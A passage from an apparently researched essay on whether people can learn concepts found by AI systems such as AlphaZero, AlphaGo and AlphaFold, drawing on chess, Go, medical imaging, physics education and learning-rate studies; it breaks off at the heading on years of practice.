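The novelty filter kept a concept only if patterns of network activity from AlphaZero's games reconstructed it more accurately than patterns from games between human grandmasters did. It removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates. Of every 1,000 initial candidates, about 24 passed the first filter and 17 or 18 passed both.

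The filter measures novelty by what human players did in recorded games, not by what they understood. A grandmaster might know a concept but never use it because she thinks it is bad. Teaching her that it works would be useful, but it would change her judgement of a concept she already had.

### Teaching the grandmasters

All four grandmasters were current or former world champions. Each studied a different set of three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept in each of three phases. In the first phase, they tried to find the best continuation unaided. In the second, they saw the same puzzles again with AlphaZero's preferred lines, and in the third they tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Each grandmaster therefore saw 36 to 48 puzzles, counting the repeated ones twice. Nobody gave them a name or description for any concept, or told them which puzzles belonged together.

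| Grandmaster | Correct before teaching | Correct after teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

The fourth grandmaster's final score differs between the preprint and published versions of Schut and colleagues' paper, though nothing important depends on the difference. The preprint gives 44%, or 7 of 16. The published table gives 7 of 15 but still lists a gain of six points, which fits the preprint's figure.

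In one of the puzzles, most players would make the natural developing move of placing a bishop on e3, as did the grandmaster who studied this concept. AlphaZero first puts the bishop on g5, provoking Black to attack it with a pawn, and then retreats it to e3. The pawn's advance weakens the defence of Black's king. Several moves later, White can give up the queen, worth nine points by the usual count, for a knight and a bishop, together worth six, and still have the better position. If the pawn had not advanced, the same sacrifice would lose.

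In another puzzle for the same concept, White prepares to sacrifice a pawn right in front of its king. The grandmaster called the key idea "not natural". Schut and colleagues tentatively describe the concept as using small tactical threats to serve long-term aims, often by improving where the pieces stand. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles before the teaching and two of the four new ones afterwards.

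Strong players are familiar with every part of this concept, including provoking weaknesses and sacrificing material, but they were surprised by the combination and by the positions in which it works. Schut and colleagues suspect that people develop habits about which ideas suit which kinds of position, and that AlphaZero has different ones. For instance, it puts less emphasis on the value of the pieces and switches more readily from one side of the board to the other. A player who learns from AlphaZero keeps the old rules about material and king safety but has to learn when to break them.

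Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues give several possible reasons for the uneven results, including harder puzzles in the final phase, concepts that are difficult to teach, and overthinking. With four puzzles per phase, a single mistake changes a concept's score by 25 points, so chance could easily explain the two falls and could also explain some of the rises.

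#### How much the chess study proves

Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12, and describe it as statistically significant. That standard error looks too small. After the teaching, the grandmasters solved 11 more puzzles in total, improving on eight of the 13 concepts and doing worse on two. With those results, the usual calculation across concepts gives a standard error of at least 0.32. The gain could still be significant, but by a much smaller margin.

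A comparison group would have been more useful than a larger sample. The student programs had one, because some of them trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games, but the grandmasters had none. They may have improved because they had just spent hours on AlphaZero's puzzles and had learned to distrust the obvious move. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, but reply that players at this level search for unobvious moves anyway. If a second group of grandmasters had studied the same number of unrelated AlphaZero positions and improved less, the difference could be attributed to the particular concepts. Without such a group, the study passes the test of new cases but not Michie's stricter test.

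The scoring also favours AlphaZero, because only its own move counts as correct. AlphaZero would therefore score 100%, so the teaching closed about 22 points of a 75-point gap. A grandmaster who found a different move of equal strength would have got no credit, and nobody tested whether the four grandmasters played better chess afterwards.

The selection of concepts also limits how far the result generalizes. The success rate of eight out of 13 applies to concepts that had already proved teachable to another program, and to learners ranked in the top 0.004% of players. It is weak evidence about the concepts that the filters removed, or about what an ordinary club player could learn. But the teaching was very basic. The grandmasters had limited time, no explanation in words and no chance to try out their own moves against AlphaZero. They might have learned more with dialogue or new terminology.

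Schut and colleagues call their study a proof of concept. It gives fairly good evidence that people can learn some ideas that came from inside a machine, which casts doubt on the assumption that human vocabulary is fixed. It can't show how much of AlphaZero's advantage such ideas would recover.

### Professional Go after AlphaGo

Go provides evidence on a much larger scale, because professionals have recorded their games for centuries and superhuman programs arrived within a couple of years. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in March 2016, and programs of similar strength became publicly available in 2017.

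In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) rated more than 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021. They used KataGo, a superhuman Go program, to estimate the chance of winning after the player's move and after the program's own choice. A move's score is 100 minus the difference in percentage points. If KataGo's choice would win 55% of the time and the player's move 52%, the move scores 97.

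The scores hardly changed for 66 years, then rose sharply after 2016. Players also began to depart from known sequences of moves earlier in the game. Shin and colleagues call a move novel if no earlier game in their records contains the same sequence of moves up to and including that move. Before the programs arrived, novel moves scored 0.61 points lower than other moves, after adjusting for the player and the stage of the game. Afterwards, familiar moves improved by 0.60 points and novel moves by 1.11, which reduced the difference to 0.09 points.

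Choi, Kang and colleagues (2023) found the same rise in quality when they examined 749,190 moves in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* The gains were largest early in the game, where uncertainty is greatest. *Computers and chess masters*, a review by Bilalić, Graf and Vaci (2024), reports from that study that quality rose by about half a percentage point within a year of the first free program and levelled off at about two points in less than two years. Younger players improved considerably more than older ones.

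Other changes in professional Go might explain the rise after 2016. The best evidence that the programs caused it comes from South Korea. Bilalić and colleagues report that players serving in the army, who had no access to the new programs, did not improve significantly, while their peers with access did. Army life differs from civilian life in other ways, but the improvement came soon after the software became freely available, which also suggests that the programs caused it.

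#### Learned ideas or memorised moves

Players could have improved by memorising what the programs play, without learning anything they could use elsewhere. Shin and colleagues checked this in five ways:

- They set aside the 40% or so of moves that matched KataGo's choice. The remaining moves had also improved.
- They looked at later stages of the opening. By move 21, 99% of games have reached a sequence that no earlier game contains, so nobody can have memorised the reply. Quality still rose for moves 21 to 50.
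- They looked at replies to an opponent who had just departed from the program's preferred moves, which would interrupt a memorised sequence. These replies improved too.
- They counted only novel moves that differed from KataGo's choice, and still found that novelty came earlier in the game.
- They added 600,000 moves from games between programs to the historical record, as if those games had taken place before 2016. If players had simply copied novelties from such games, their moves would no longer count as new. The trend barely changed.

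Each check could miss memorised moves. A player who remembers the program's second choice would not match its first. At 60 moves a game, 600,000 moves amount to about 10,000 games, which may be a small part of what professionals see in private study. More importantly, professionals learn standard corner sequences, called joseki, and could play a memorised one in any number of games where the board as a whole is new.

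But a player who remembers a corner sequence and can tell when it suits the rest of the board has learned something reusable, and a concept requires nothing more. The checks rule out the narrowest kind of memorisation, repeating whole openings, but they don't show how general the new knowledge is.

Some players do copy the programs. According to Digital Watch's *How AI changed the way Go players think*, professionals now practise daily by reproducing the moves that programs suggest, and many players and fans find the resulting openings repetitive. The article also reports that Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked player, matches the programs' choices more than 37% of the time. This is weaker evidence of copying than it seems, because about 40% of all the professional moves in Shin and colleagues' data, most of them from before AlphaGo, matched KataGo's choice. However, the two figures may cover different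 stages of the game. In chess, a reader's comment on the essay *How Go Players Disempower Themselves to AI* describes players who memorise long computer lines and flounder as soon as the game leaves them. Such players would fail the test of new cases, though this evidence is only an anecdote.

*AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (2026) analyzes whole games instead of single moves. It measures how strongly different parts of the board depend on one another in professional games from 1980 to 2026. Since the AI programs arrived, professionals have sustained more tightly connected positions than earlier generations did. The strongest programs now score about the same as these players on this measure, or only slightly higher. Copying a few openings would probably not produce this change, since a player has to handle the complications that follow. However, the measure describes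 only the positions that arise and is not direct evidence of what players understand about them.

#### How new the new ideas were

Move 37 seems to have entered human play. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reprints an interview in which David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, explains why the move was so strange. It was a shoulder hit, which presses on an opposing stone from diagonally above. Teachers tell players to use it only on the third or fourth line from the edge, but AlphaGo used it on the fifth. AlphaGo had estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would play there, according to *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* (2022). Silver says that players now consider the move reasonable and that it is part of Go knowledge. Players can evidently use it without anyone having stated the general pattern behind it.

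Silver also describes how AlphaGo Zero, a successor trained without human games, developed over 40 days. It rediscovered the joseki that people had refined over centuries, then replaced some of them with its own. Professionals study the new joseki and play them in top competitions.

The rediscovery suggests that human and machine concepts of Go already overlapped a great deal. Beheim (2025), in *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, reaches a similar conclusion from 118,348 games played between people from 1600 to 2024. He classifies openings mainly by their first two moves, and finds that a burst of change in 2018 soon faded without producing a new family of openings. Experiments by Japanese professionals in the early 1930s changed the game far more. Beheim remarks that AlphaGo's play would have been revolutionary to players in 1916, but was not necessarily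 so to players in 2016.

Beheim's classification is coarse, so it could miss improvements deeper in the game, where Shin and colleagues found them. The two studies are compatible if players learned from the programs how to continue better from openings they already used.

The long history of human Go also bears on whether human vocabulary is fixed. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* describes replaying 300 years of human games through a program like AlphaGo Zero. Human moves increasingly matched the program's choices over those centuries, and agreement rose steeply after 2017. People had therefore been moving towards the machine's way of playing long before it existed, and they moved faster once they could study it.

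Human Go players remain far behind AlphaGo Zero. Beheim notes that no human player has had a rating above 3,900, while AlphaGo Zero reached 5,185. Under the usual rating formula, a 1,285-point difference means the weaker side would win about one game in 1,600. Much of that difference may come from search, which a person could not acquire by learning.

The performance a program loses by being legible differs from the gap between people and programs. A legible Go program could search as deeply as any other, as long as it judged positions by concepts that people understand. The Go studies show that players' knowledge grew, but none of the researchers built such a program from the new knowledge and tested how well it played. The new knowledge could improve a legible program by more or less than the two points by which human moves improved.

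### Keeping a discovery after the machine has gone

A concept stays in the human vocabulary only if people pass it on. In *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries*, Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2025) tested this with 1,155 participants, and they included the comparison group that the chess study lacked.

The participants played a puzzle in which they chose ten moves through a network of linked nodes. Each link changed their score, from a loss of 50 points to a gain of 400. The best routes began with losses, because only those links led to the ones worth 400. People tend to avoid early losses, so Brinkmann and colleagues expected people to miss these routes and a simple learning program to find them within minutes. In the five minutes of individual practice, people in the first generation completed six networks and the programs completed 1,000.

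There were 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. In 15 of them, three players in the first generation were programs, and all the other players in the experiment were human. From the second generation on, players saw the average scores of five players from the previous generation and chose one to learn from. They knew that some of the players might be machines, but not which ones. They watched the chosen player's moves, copied them and then tried the same network themselves. Later they solved new networks as a demonstration for the next generation. Every network was different, so players had to learn a general strategy.

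One of the 600 people in the human-only populations found the best strategy unaided, and four others learned it from that player. In the mixed populations, 90% of the players who could learn directly from the programs chose to do so. In nine of these 15 populations, at least one player in every later generation used the strategy, but in the other six it spread at first and then died out.

The players had learned an idea as well as a series of moves. In the mixed populations, about 30% to 50% of players in each generation wrote that they accepted losses on purpose. Nobody passed these notes on, so each generation had worked out the idea by watching. In the human-only populations, almost nobody mentioned the idea, except in the one population where a player had discovered it.

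Players who learned directly from the programs scored about 405 points more than players in the corresponding generation of the human-only populations, but three generations later the advantage had fallen to about 229 points. The size of a human vocabulary therefore depends on how well people retain concepts as well as how fast they learn them. A count of concepts taught would overstate that size if later learners lose some.

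#### Three conditions for uptake

Brinkmann and colleagues propose that a machine discovery permanently changes human practice when it meets three conditions. It has to be hard enough that people would rarely find it themselves. People have to be able to learn it and pass it on. And its advantage has to be visible, so that learners choose to copy the players who use it.

They tested these conditions further in a computer simulation where machines found strategies 1,000 times as readily as the simulated people did. The machines brought a lasting benefit only if the strategy was hard for people to discover but not too hard to pass on. When learners copied a random predecessor instead of the most successful one, this benefit disappeared.

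The last result matters for legibility because success is often hard to see outside a game. The players in the experiment could compare scores, but a doctor who adopts a machine's concept may wait years to find out whether her patients do better, and an overseer may never learn which of her approvals were mistakes. In such cases, a useful concept could fail to spread even though people are able to learn it.

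The strategy added little to anyone's vocabulary. "Accept losses early to reach bigger gains later" uses ordinary words, and anyone who has saved money or studied for an exam knows the idea. People didn't know that it applied here. The experiment shows that people can adopt and keep a strategy that a machine found, but it leaves open whether they could do the same with a concept they can't put into words.

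### Protein folding and the human eye

Brinkmann and colleagues use AlphaFold as an example of a system whose discoveries have not become new human intuitions, unlike those of AlphaGo and AlphaZero. AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins at a superhuman level. In their scheme, the discovery was hard to make and its advantage is obvious, but people can't learn it or pass it on. Biologists use AlphaFold as a tool. A public database now holds its predictions for more than 200 million proteins, according to *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026).

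The contrast reflects only what has happened so far, since Brinkmann and colleagues did not try to teach anyone concepts from AlphaFold. Its predictions may depend on a huge number of small regularities, with nothing compact enough for a person to learn, or on teachable concepts that nobody has extracted. The method that worked on AlphaZero compares good and bad lines of play, so it would need adapting for proteins, which have no moves. If AlphaFold contains nothing compact enough to learn, a legible system for predicting protein shapes would stay well behind it however long biologists studied.

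Go professionals have to play without a computer, so they have every reason to learn strategies from computer play. Scientists do not have the same need to carry knowledge in their heads. A biologist who needs a protein's shape, for example, can look it up. This may partly explain why people lack intuition about AlphaFold.

King recalls that, by 1990, he and a colleague had used a program to find comprehensible rules that predict a protein's local structure from its sequence. Rules of this kind meet Michie's strong standard. They would meet his ultra-strong standard only if biologists also predicted better with the rules than they could from studying the same proteins without them.

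In medicine, researchers have trained people to make a distinction that a machine had found. Neural networks can tell a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina, which eye doctors had not known how to do. Delavari and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, trained such a network and used images showing what influenced its answers to list 14 possible differences between male and female eyes. Nine held up in a second set of photographs, and five of those held up in a third. In male eyes, for example, the blood vessels had more branches and the area around the optic nerve was darker.

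They then taught these features to 26 ophthalmologists. Before the training, the ophthalmologists did no better than chance or than a group of 31 people without medical expertise. Their scores rose significantly after the training.

These doctors gained an ability that none of them had before, which would be impossible with a fixed vocabulary. They learned it from descriptions in familiar terms such as vessels, branches and darkness, so the distinction was already within the definable vocabulary. Researchers had to turn the network's behaviour into hypotheses and discard nine of the 14 before they could teach anything. The doctors did not learn any other features the network may rely on that could not be described in this way.

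## How fast students learn concepts that conflict with their beliefs

The features that distinguish male from female eyes did not contradict anything the ophthalmologists believed. Science students often have a harder time, because a lesson may contradict something they have believed since childhood. Education researchers have measured how much these students learn from a course and how much practice they need. Science is easier to teach than a machine's concepts, because other people already understand the material, textbooks explain it and teachers know the right answers.

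### Force and the shopping trolley

Suppose someone pushes a loaded trolley across a car park against 20 newtons of friction. She has to keep pushing with 20 newtons to hold a steady speed, and when she lets go, the trolley soon stops. After years of such experience, people come to believe that motion needs a push, and that a moving object nobody is pushing must carry a force inside it that gradually runs out.

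Newton's second law gives a different account:

acceleration = total force / mass

While she pushes, the two forces cancel, so the acceleration is (20 − 20)/40 = 0 and the speed stays the same. When she lets go, only friction acts, so the acceleration is −20/40 = −0.5 metres per second every second, and a trolley moving at 1 metre per second stops in two seconds. Friction stops the trolley, which would otherwise roll on indefinitely, but the everyday explanation is that it stops because a force has run out.

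Learning the trolley's mass is enrichment, because it adds a fact and leaves "force" and "motion" as they were. Shtulman (2014) gives the discovery of Neptune as a similar case, and contrasts it with the discovery that the planets orbit the sun. Neptune was one more planet, but the second discovery changed what counted as a planet, since the Earth became one. Newton's law also requires restructuring. Students have to stop thinking of force as something a moving object has and think of it as something one object exerts on another. They also have to treat rest and steady motion, which seem like opposites, as the same case, because the total force is zero in both.

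### Accounts of conceptual change

Psychologists call this kind of restructuring conceptual change. In 1982 George Posner and colleagues compared it to the way scientists switch theories and proposed that students abandon a belief only when they are dissatisfied with it and find the alternative intelligible, plausible and fruitful. Dissatisfaction is hard to produce in the trolley example because the everyday rule works well in a car park.

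Shtulman and Valcarcel (2011), in *Ghosts of Theories Past*, summarise several later accounts. Susan Carey proposes that students draw new distinctions and drop old ones, such as the one between rest and steady motion. Michelene Chi describes the change as moving a concept from one basic category to another, for example from substances to processes. Stella Vosniadou holds that students must revise the core assumptions of a whole framework, such as the assumption that only motion needs explaining. Vosniadou and Skopeliti (2013) add that this takes a long time and produces mixtures of old and new ideas along the way. For instance, a student might accept that gravity pulls on a ball throughout its flight but still believe the ball carries a force from the hand that threw it.

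These accounts all assume that students start with a fairly coherent theory. diSessa (2002) argues that they start with many small intuitions, each of which comes to mind only in certain situations, and that most research on conceptual change has greatly oversimplified the process. A student might think a thrown ball carries a force but never think this about a sliding ice puck. If diSessa is right, the teacher has no single belief to overturn, and the student has to learn situation by situation when each intuition applies.

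The disagreement affects how to test whether someone has learned a machine's concept. An overseer whose old ideas form one theory should make similar mistakes everywhere, so a few test cases could reveal them. If her old ideas are separate intuitions, she might use the new concept correctly in every case she practised but fall back on an old intuition when the setting changes.

### How much a physics course teaches

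The Force Concept Inventory is a multiple-choice test about force and motion that students can understand before they have studied physics. Each question has one Newtonian answer and four wrong ones, which the test's designers made tempting by drawing on interviews with students. A student who guessed randomly would score 20% on average, and one who consistently follows everyday beliefs may score lower.

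*Interactive-engagement versus traditional methods* (Hake, 1998) collected results on this test and an earlier version of it from 62 introductory courses with 6,542 students. In the 14 traditional courses, students mainly listened to lectures, followed set procedures in the laboratory and solved routine problems. The other 48 made substantial use of interactive methods, in which students worked through ideas and got immediate feedback from classmates or teachers.

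To compare classes that started at different levels, Hake divided each class's improvement by the largest improvement it could have made. The result is the normalised gain:

g = (average after − average before) / (100 − average before)

A class that rises from 40% to 55% has gained 15 of a possible 60 points, so its normalised gain is 0.25. A class that rises from 80% to 85% has the same normalised gain, because it has gained 5 of a possible 20.

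The traditional courses averaged 0.23 and the interactive ones 0.48. University students in the survey scored 48% on average before their course. From that score, an average traditional course would raise a class to about 60%, and an average interactive one to about 73%. None of the 62 courses closed as much as 70% of the gap. Earlier testing at Arizona State University, which Hake cites, found that students learned about the same amount from four professors with very different lecturing styles, so better lecturers would probably not have solved the problem.

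The comparison probably makes interactive teaching look more effective than it is. Hake asked teachers to send in their results, and those who had tried a new method and got poor results had little reason to reply. Students were also not randomly assigned to courses. Hake acknowledges the bias, and says the survey was meant to test whether interactive methods can do much better than traditional ones, not to measure how well the average course does.

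The figure for traditional teaching has changed little. *Dominant misconceptions and alluvial flows between Engineering and Physical Science students* (2024) cites a more recent average of 0.22 from PhysPort, a website for physics teachers. The advantage of interactive teaching is harder to measure in small samples. In *Introduction of interactive learning into French university physics classrooms* (2013), interactive classes had more than twice the normalised gain of traditional ones. The difference was not statistically significant in a simple comparison of gains, but was in another analysis.

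The trouble lies partly in the measure. If one student rises from 20% to 60% and another falls from 90% to 80%, their individual gains are 0.5 and −1, which average −0.25. Yet the pair's average score rises from 55% to 70%, a gain of 0.33. Hake used class averages, which avoids this problem but doesn't show that some students got worse.

These courses usually last a term or more, but students may spend only part of that time on force and motion. *Sixteen years of Collaborative Learning through Active Sense-making in Physics (CLASP)* (2012) describes an interactive course at the University of California, Davis, that spent about 3.3 weeks on motion, forces, Newton's laws and momentum. The 898 students who took the test started with 31% of the answers right and had an average normalised gain of 0.39, which would bring them to about 58%.

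Interactive teaching helps in other sciences too. *Active learning increases student performance in science, engineering, and mathematics* (Freeman, Eddy and colleagues, 2014) combined 225 studies that compared lectures with active learning, which covers any teaching that has students do more than listen and take notes. Active learning raised scores by 0.47 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the middle of a lecture class to its 68th percentile. On average, 33.8% of students failed or withdrew in lecture courses, compared with 21.8% in active learning courses.

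Freeman and colleagues found that active learning raised scores more on tests like the Force Concept Inventory than on ordinary exams. Studies that assigned students at random gave about the same result as the rest, so the gain probably doesn't come from better students choosing active classes. But the instructors had volunteered to use active learning, and reluctant ones might achieve less.

### How much practice a small skill takes

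Course results cover many ideas at once and don't show how much practice each one takes. Koedinger, Carvalho and colleagues (2023), in *An astonishing regularity in student learning rate*, estimated this from 1.3 million attempts at exercises in online practice systems. The 27 datasets came from nearly 7,000 students, from elementary school to college, who were studying subjects such as mathematics, science and languages. Each exercise tested a small skill and gave further instruction after a mistake. The model is a straight line for each student and skill:

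log-odds of a correct answer = starting level + learning rate × earlier attempts

Students typically started at 65% accuracy, even after lectures or reading. Their log-odds (the natural logarithm of the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong) rose by about 0.1 with each attempt. Reaching 80% accuracy means raising the log-odds from 0.62 to 1.39, which would take about eight attempts. Koedinger and colleagues estimate slightly over seven.

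Lee, Klotz and colleagues (2026) report in *Revisiting the Regularity of Student Learning Rate* that a student at the 25th percentile of starting knowledge needed about 13 attempts to reach 80%, while one at the 75th percentile needed about 4. Students at the same percentiles of learning rate needed about 8 and 7 attempts. The gap in learning rate between the 25th and 75th percentiles was about seven times as large for skills (0.132) as for students (0.018). If machine concepts vary as much, the average time to learn one would be a poor guide to how long any particular concept takes.

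Simpson, Norberg and Fancsali, in *Replicating an “Astonishing Regularity in Student Learning Rate”*, also found small differences in learning rate among more than 15,000 students studying six mathematics topics. They work for Carnegie Learning, whose tutoring program supplied their data. *Mathematics Matters or Maybe Not* reports a similar pattern in general chemistry, where less prepared students started lower but improved about as fast as the others.

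Lee and colleagues show that the similarity in students' learning rates depends on which attempts researchers include. They obtained 26 of the original datasets. In the 20 that allowed the comparison, they fitted the same model to only the first ten attempts at each skill. Estimated differences between students in starting knowledge barely changed, but estimated differences in learning rate more than doubled in the typical dataset.

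Lee and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. People usually improve fastest at the beginning, so a line fitted to a few early attempts is steeper than a line fitted to fifty. Many tutoring programs also let students move on once they have mastered a skill, so the fastest learners leave the shortest records. When Lee and colleagues separated short runs of practice from long ones in one set of middle-school geometry data, students one standard deviation above the average learned about 1.2 times as fast as students one standard deviation below it in the long runs, and twice as fast in the short runs.

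In *Critique of Paper*, Skycak objects that the model leaves out what students learn from the lesson before the exercises begin. A student who understands most of the lesson starts the exercises at a higher level, and the model counts what she learned as prior knowledge, even if she has just learned it faster than everyone else.

The estimate of how much practice a skill needs is better supported than the claim that everyone learns at the same rate. Lee and colleagues' shorter records also gave a higher average learning rate, but the difference would save students only a couple of attempts. However, Carnegie Mellon University's *The myth of the fast learner* quotes the research team as saying that these systems provide favourable conditions, with active practice and immediate feedback. Many of the skills, such as finding the area of a circle, also don't conflict with anything students believe.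 Seven or eight attempts is therefore plausible for enrichment after a lesson, but probably far too low for restructuring.

### Old beliefs in trained scientists

A student who gives Newton's answer in an exam may still hold the everyday belief that conflicts with it. Shtulman and Valcarcel asked 65 undergraduates to judge 200 statements as true or false as quickly as they could. Everyday belief and science agree on half of the statements, such as "The moon revolves around the Earth", and conflict on the other half, such as "The sun revolves around the Earth". Students made more mistakes on the conflicting statements in all ten subjects, and were significantly slower on them in most subjects. In mechanics, they judged 78% of the non-conflicting statements correctly but only 50% of the conflicting ones, the score expected from guessing.

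Some of these students may never have learned Newton's theory, so physicists provide a better test. Allaire-Duquette, Brault Foisy and colleagues (2021), in *An fMRI study of scientists with a Ph.D. in physics*, gave 25 physicists a similar task in a brain scanner. The physicists correctly judged 96% of the physics statements that agreed with everyday belief and 81% of those that conflicted with it. They took an average of 3.5 seconds to answer the first kind and 4.2 seconds to answer the second.

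The conflicting statements also produced more activity in frontal brain areas that researchers associate with suppressing a first response. This fits the idea that the physicists were holding back an old belief, but the activity might also have increased simply because the statements were harder. Memory experiments give separate evidence. According to Cognition and Culture's *How persistent are intuitive (erroneous) beliefs?*, people who watch a moving object vanish tend to remember it further along its path, in a position that fits the everyday theory better than Newton's. Allaire-Duquette and colleagues cite research in which physicists showed the same bias as novices.

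Further teaching seems to help people choose the right answer without removing the conflict. Shtulman and Young (2024), in *Tempering the tension between science and intuition*, gave 138 undergraduates a tutorial refuting common misconceptions about life and matter, such as the idea that air has no weight. Afterwards the students judged statements on which science and intuition conflict more accurately, but no faster. Shtulman and Young also warn that some earlier studies tested scientists outside their specialities. A biologist who studies reactions inside cells may rarely think about whether plants are alive, so her hesitation over that question is weak evidence about what expertise can achieve.

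People apparently keep their old concepts even after a doctorate, as the rule about larger vocabularies requires, but they may not always use the better concept. An overseer who has learned a machine's concept may still judge by her old one when she is in a hurry. The extra half-second would hardly matter for a legible system, but additional errors like the physicists' would. Giving reviewers more time or reminding them which concept applies might prevent some of these errors.

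### Discoveries that became easier to learn

Other evidence points the opposite way. In the late seventeenth century, Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz were among the few people who understood calculus. Many students now learn it in school. Albert Einstein published special relativity in 1905, and physics students now usually study it early in their degrees. Ronfard, Brown and colleagues (2021) studied children learning the theory of natural selection, which Charles Darwin published in middle age after working on it for two decades.

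One reason for the change is that later thinkers found simpler ways to express these discoveries. In the third century BC, Archimedes found the area between a parabola and a straight line that cuts across it. He filled the region with smaller and smaller triangles and proved that their areas, in the proportions 1 + 1/4 + 1/16 and so on, add up to 4/3 of the first triangle. For the region between the curve y = x² and the line y = 1, where the first triangle has an area of 1, a student who knows calculus needs only one line:

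∫₋₁¹ (1 − x²) dx = 2 − 2/3 = 4/3

The student has to learn calculus first, which takes months, but the same few rules then solve thousands of other problems. James Clerk Maxwell's 1865 theory of electromagnetism had 20 equations, and two decades later Oliver Heaviside used vectors to rewrite its core as the four that students learn today. Hermann Minkowski also simplified special relativity in 1908 by treating space and time as a single geometry, which lets students work out many of its strange effects from a diagram.

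In Rule and Piantadosi's terms, a good reformulation reduces R, the information a learner still has to take in before she can use a concept. A concept that took years of study when it was new might therefore take a few weeks a century later, and a forecast based on the original learning time would greatly underestimate how fast the human vocabulary could grow.

Reformulation accounts for only part of the improvement, because people also spend longer in school than they used to and start with more mathematics. Nor does it always make it easier for students to restructure their beliefs. Better notation helps them calculate how a trolley moves but does little to weaken the belief that it needs a push to keep moving. Newton published his laws of motion in 1687, and generations of mathematicians and textbook writers have simplified them since, yet students in traditional courses still closed less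 than a quarter of the gap between their starting score and a perfect score on the Force Concept Inventory.

The delay before a reformulation also varies widely. Minkowski's came after three years and Heaviside's after about twenty, while physicists took decades to turn Newton's largely geometrical proofs into the equations students now use. Until someone finds a better formulation of a new machine concept, people who want to use it have to learn it in the form the machine or its developers can provide.

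### What carries over to machine concepts

The difference between enrichment and restructuring should also apply to concepts discovered by machines, because it depends on what learners already believe rather than on who made the discovery. A doctor might need only a lesson and a handful of practice cases to learn a new visual sign of disease. If a machine's concept contradicts how she understands the disease, weeks of teaching might give her only a partial grasp of it. The grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's ideas were closer to the second case, because they had to go against habits that had worked well for them for years.

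Teaching methods probably matter for a machine's concepts too, and they could change the waiting loss considerably. Hake found almost no correlation between a class's starting score and its normalised gain. As a rough illustration, if each course on a machine's concepts closed the same share of the remaining gap, three courses at Hake's traditional average of 0.23 would close 54% of the original gap, and three at the interactive average of 0.48 would close 86%. Real learners might slow down after learning the easier ideas, and points on a test are not the same as points of performance in a hospital.

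Feedback is harder to reproduce for a machine's concept. The designers of the Force Concept Inventory could interview students, compare their mistakes with an established theory and build those mistakes into the test. A similar test for a machine's concept would be much harder to write because nobody knows the common misunderstandings in advance.

Most of the evidence comes from students taking a course, whereas the first people to learn a machine's concept would probably be specialists with strong reasons to master it. Their knowledge would help them learn concepts that fit it, but their long experience could make old ideas harder to override when a new concept conflicts with them.

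The science curriculum is also a biased sample of concepts, because it includes only those that someone thought of and teachers managed to pass on to many others. Concepts that people could not grasp were never taught, so they could not lower the scores. A network's concepts are not filtered this way, and some may be harder to learn than anything in a physics course.

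## How many concepts experts acquire, and over how long

A physics course lasts a few months, but people who oversee advanced AI systems would probably keep learning for years. Psychologists have estimated how many patterns chess masters know and how long they practised, which gives some idea of how much one person can learn in that time. Vocabulary research provides a second estimate, of how many words ordinary people learn over a lifetime.

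### What a chess master sees

*Perception in Chess* (Chase and Simon, 1973) reports that the psychologist Adriaan de Groot found chess masters considered about as many moves as weaker players, or even fewer, but the moves they considered were better. The masters could also reconstruct a position almost perfectly after looking at it for about five seconds.

Chase and Simon repeated this memory test with a master, a strong amateur and a beginner. They showed each player positions from real games, with 24 to 26 pieces on the board, for five seconds each. On average the master put about 16 pieces on the right squares, the amateur eight and the beginner four. When the pieces stood on random squares, the master did no better than the others, and all three did worse than the beginner had done on real positions. The master's advantage therefore came from knowing chess, not from a better general memory.

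Chase and Simon's explanation is chunking, which means remembering a group of pieces as a single item. If short-term memory holds about five items and a master remembers 20 pieces, each item must contain about four pieces. A castled king behind three pawns is one item to a master and four to a beginner. To find where chunks began and ended, Chase and Simon timed the players as they put the pieces down. Pieces from the same chunk tended to follow one another within two seconds, and a longer pause suggested the player was recalling a new chunk.

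A chunk is a concept in the sense used here if it helps a player choose a move. Chase and Simon think it does, because a master who recognises a pattern also sees which moves are worth examining.

### How many patterns a master knows

In 1973 Simon and colleagues estimated that a chess master knows roughly 50,000 chunks, about the size of a college-educated person's vocabulary. The psychologist Dennis Holding thought this was far too high. If masters use one chunk for a pattern whether the pieces are White or Black, the total falls by half, and it falls further if the same chunk works anywhere on the board.

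Gobet and Simon (1996), in *Recall of random and distorted chess positions*, tested this objection by showing 25 players mirror images of real positions. Reversing left and right keeps every relation between the pieces but moves them to different squares. Masters placed 77% of the pieces correctly when left and right were unchanged, and 63% when they were reversed. Gobet and Simon conclude that chunks are tied to particular squares and that 50,000 chunks is not an excessive estimate.

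Their experiment is a better reply to Holding on location than on colour. Swapping White and Black made no reliable difference to the players. It also made little difference to a computer simulation that stored White and Black patterns separately, so the result doesn't show whether people need one chunk or two.

*Five Seconds or Sixty?*, by Gobet and Simon, reports a later simulation that gave a much higher total. A program that had learned chunks from masters' games needed about 500 of them to remember positions as well as strong amateurs, 10,000 to match the next level of player, and 300,000 to do almost as well as masters. Gobet and Simon acknowledge that they have no strong independent evidence of how many chunks masters know.

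The program also used templates, larger patterns that arise from familiar openings. A template fixes the position of about a dozen pieces and leaves slots for details that vary from game to game. Gobet and Simon suggested in 1996 that a master knows several thousand templates and may need hours to learn each one. A master's vocabulary could therefore contain a few thousand concepts or a few hundred thousand, depending on what counts as a concept.

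### Years of practice

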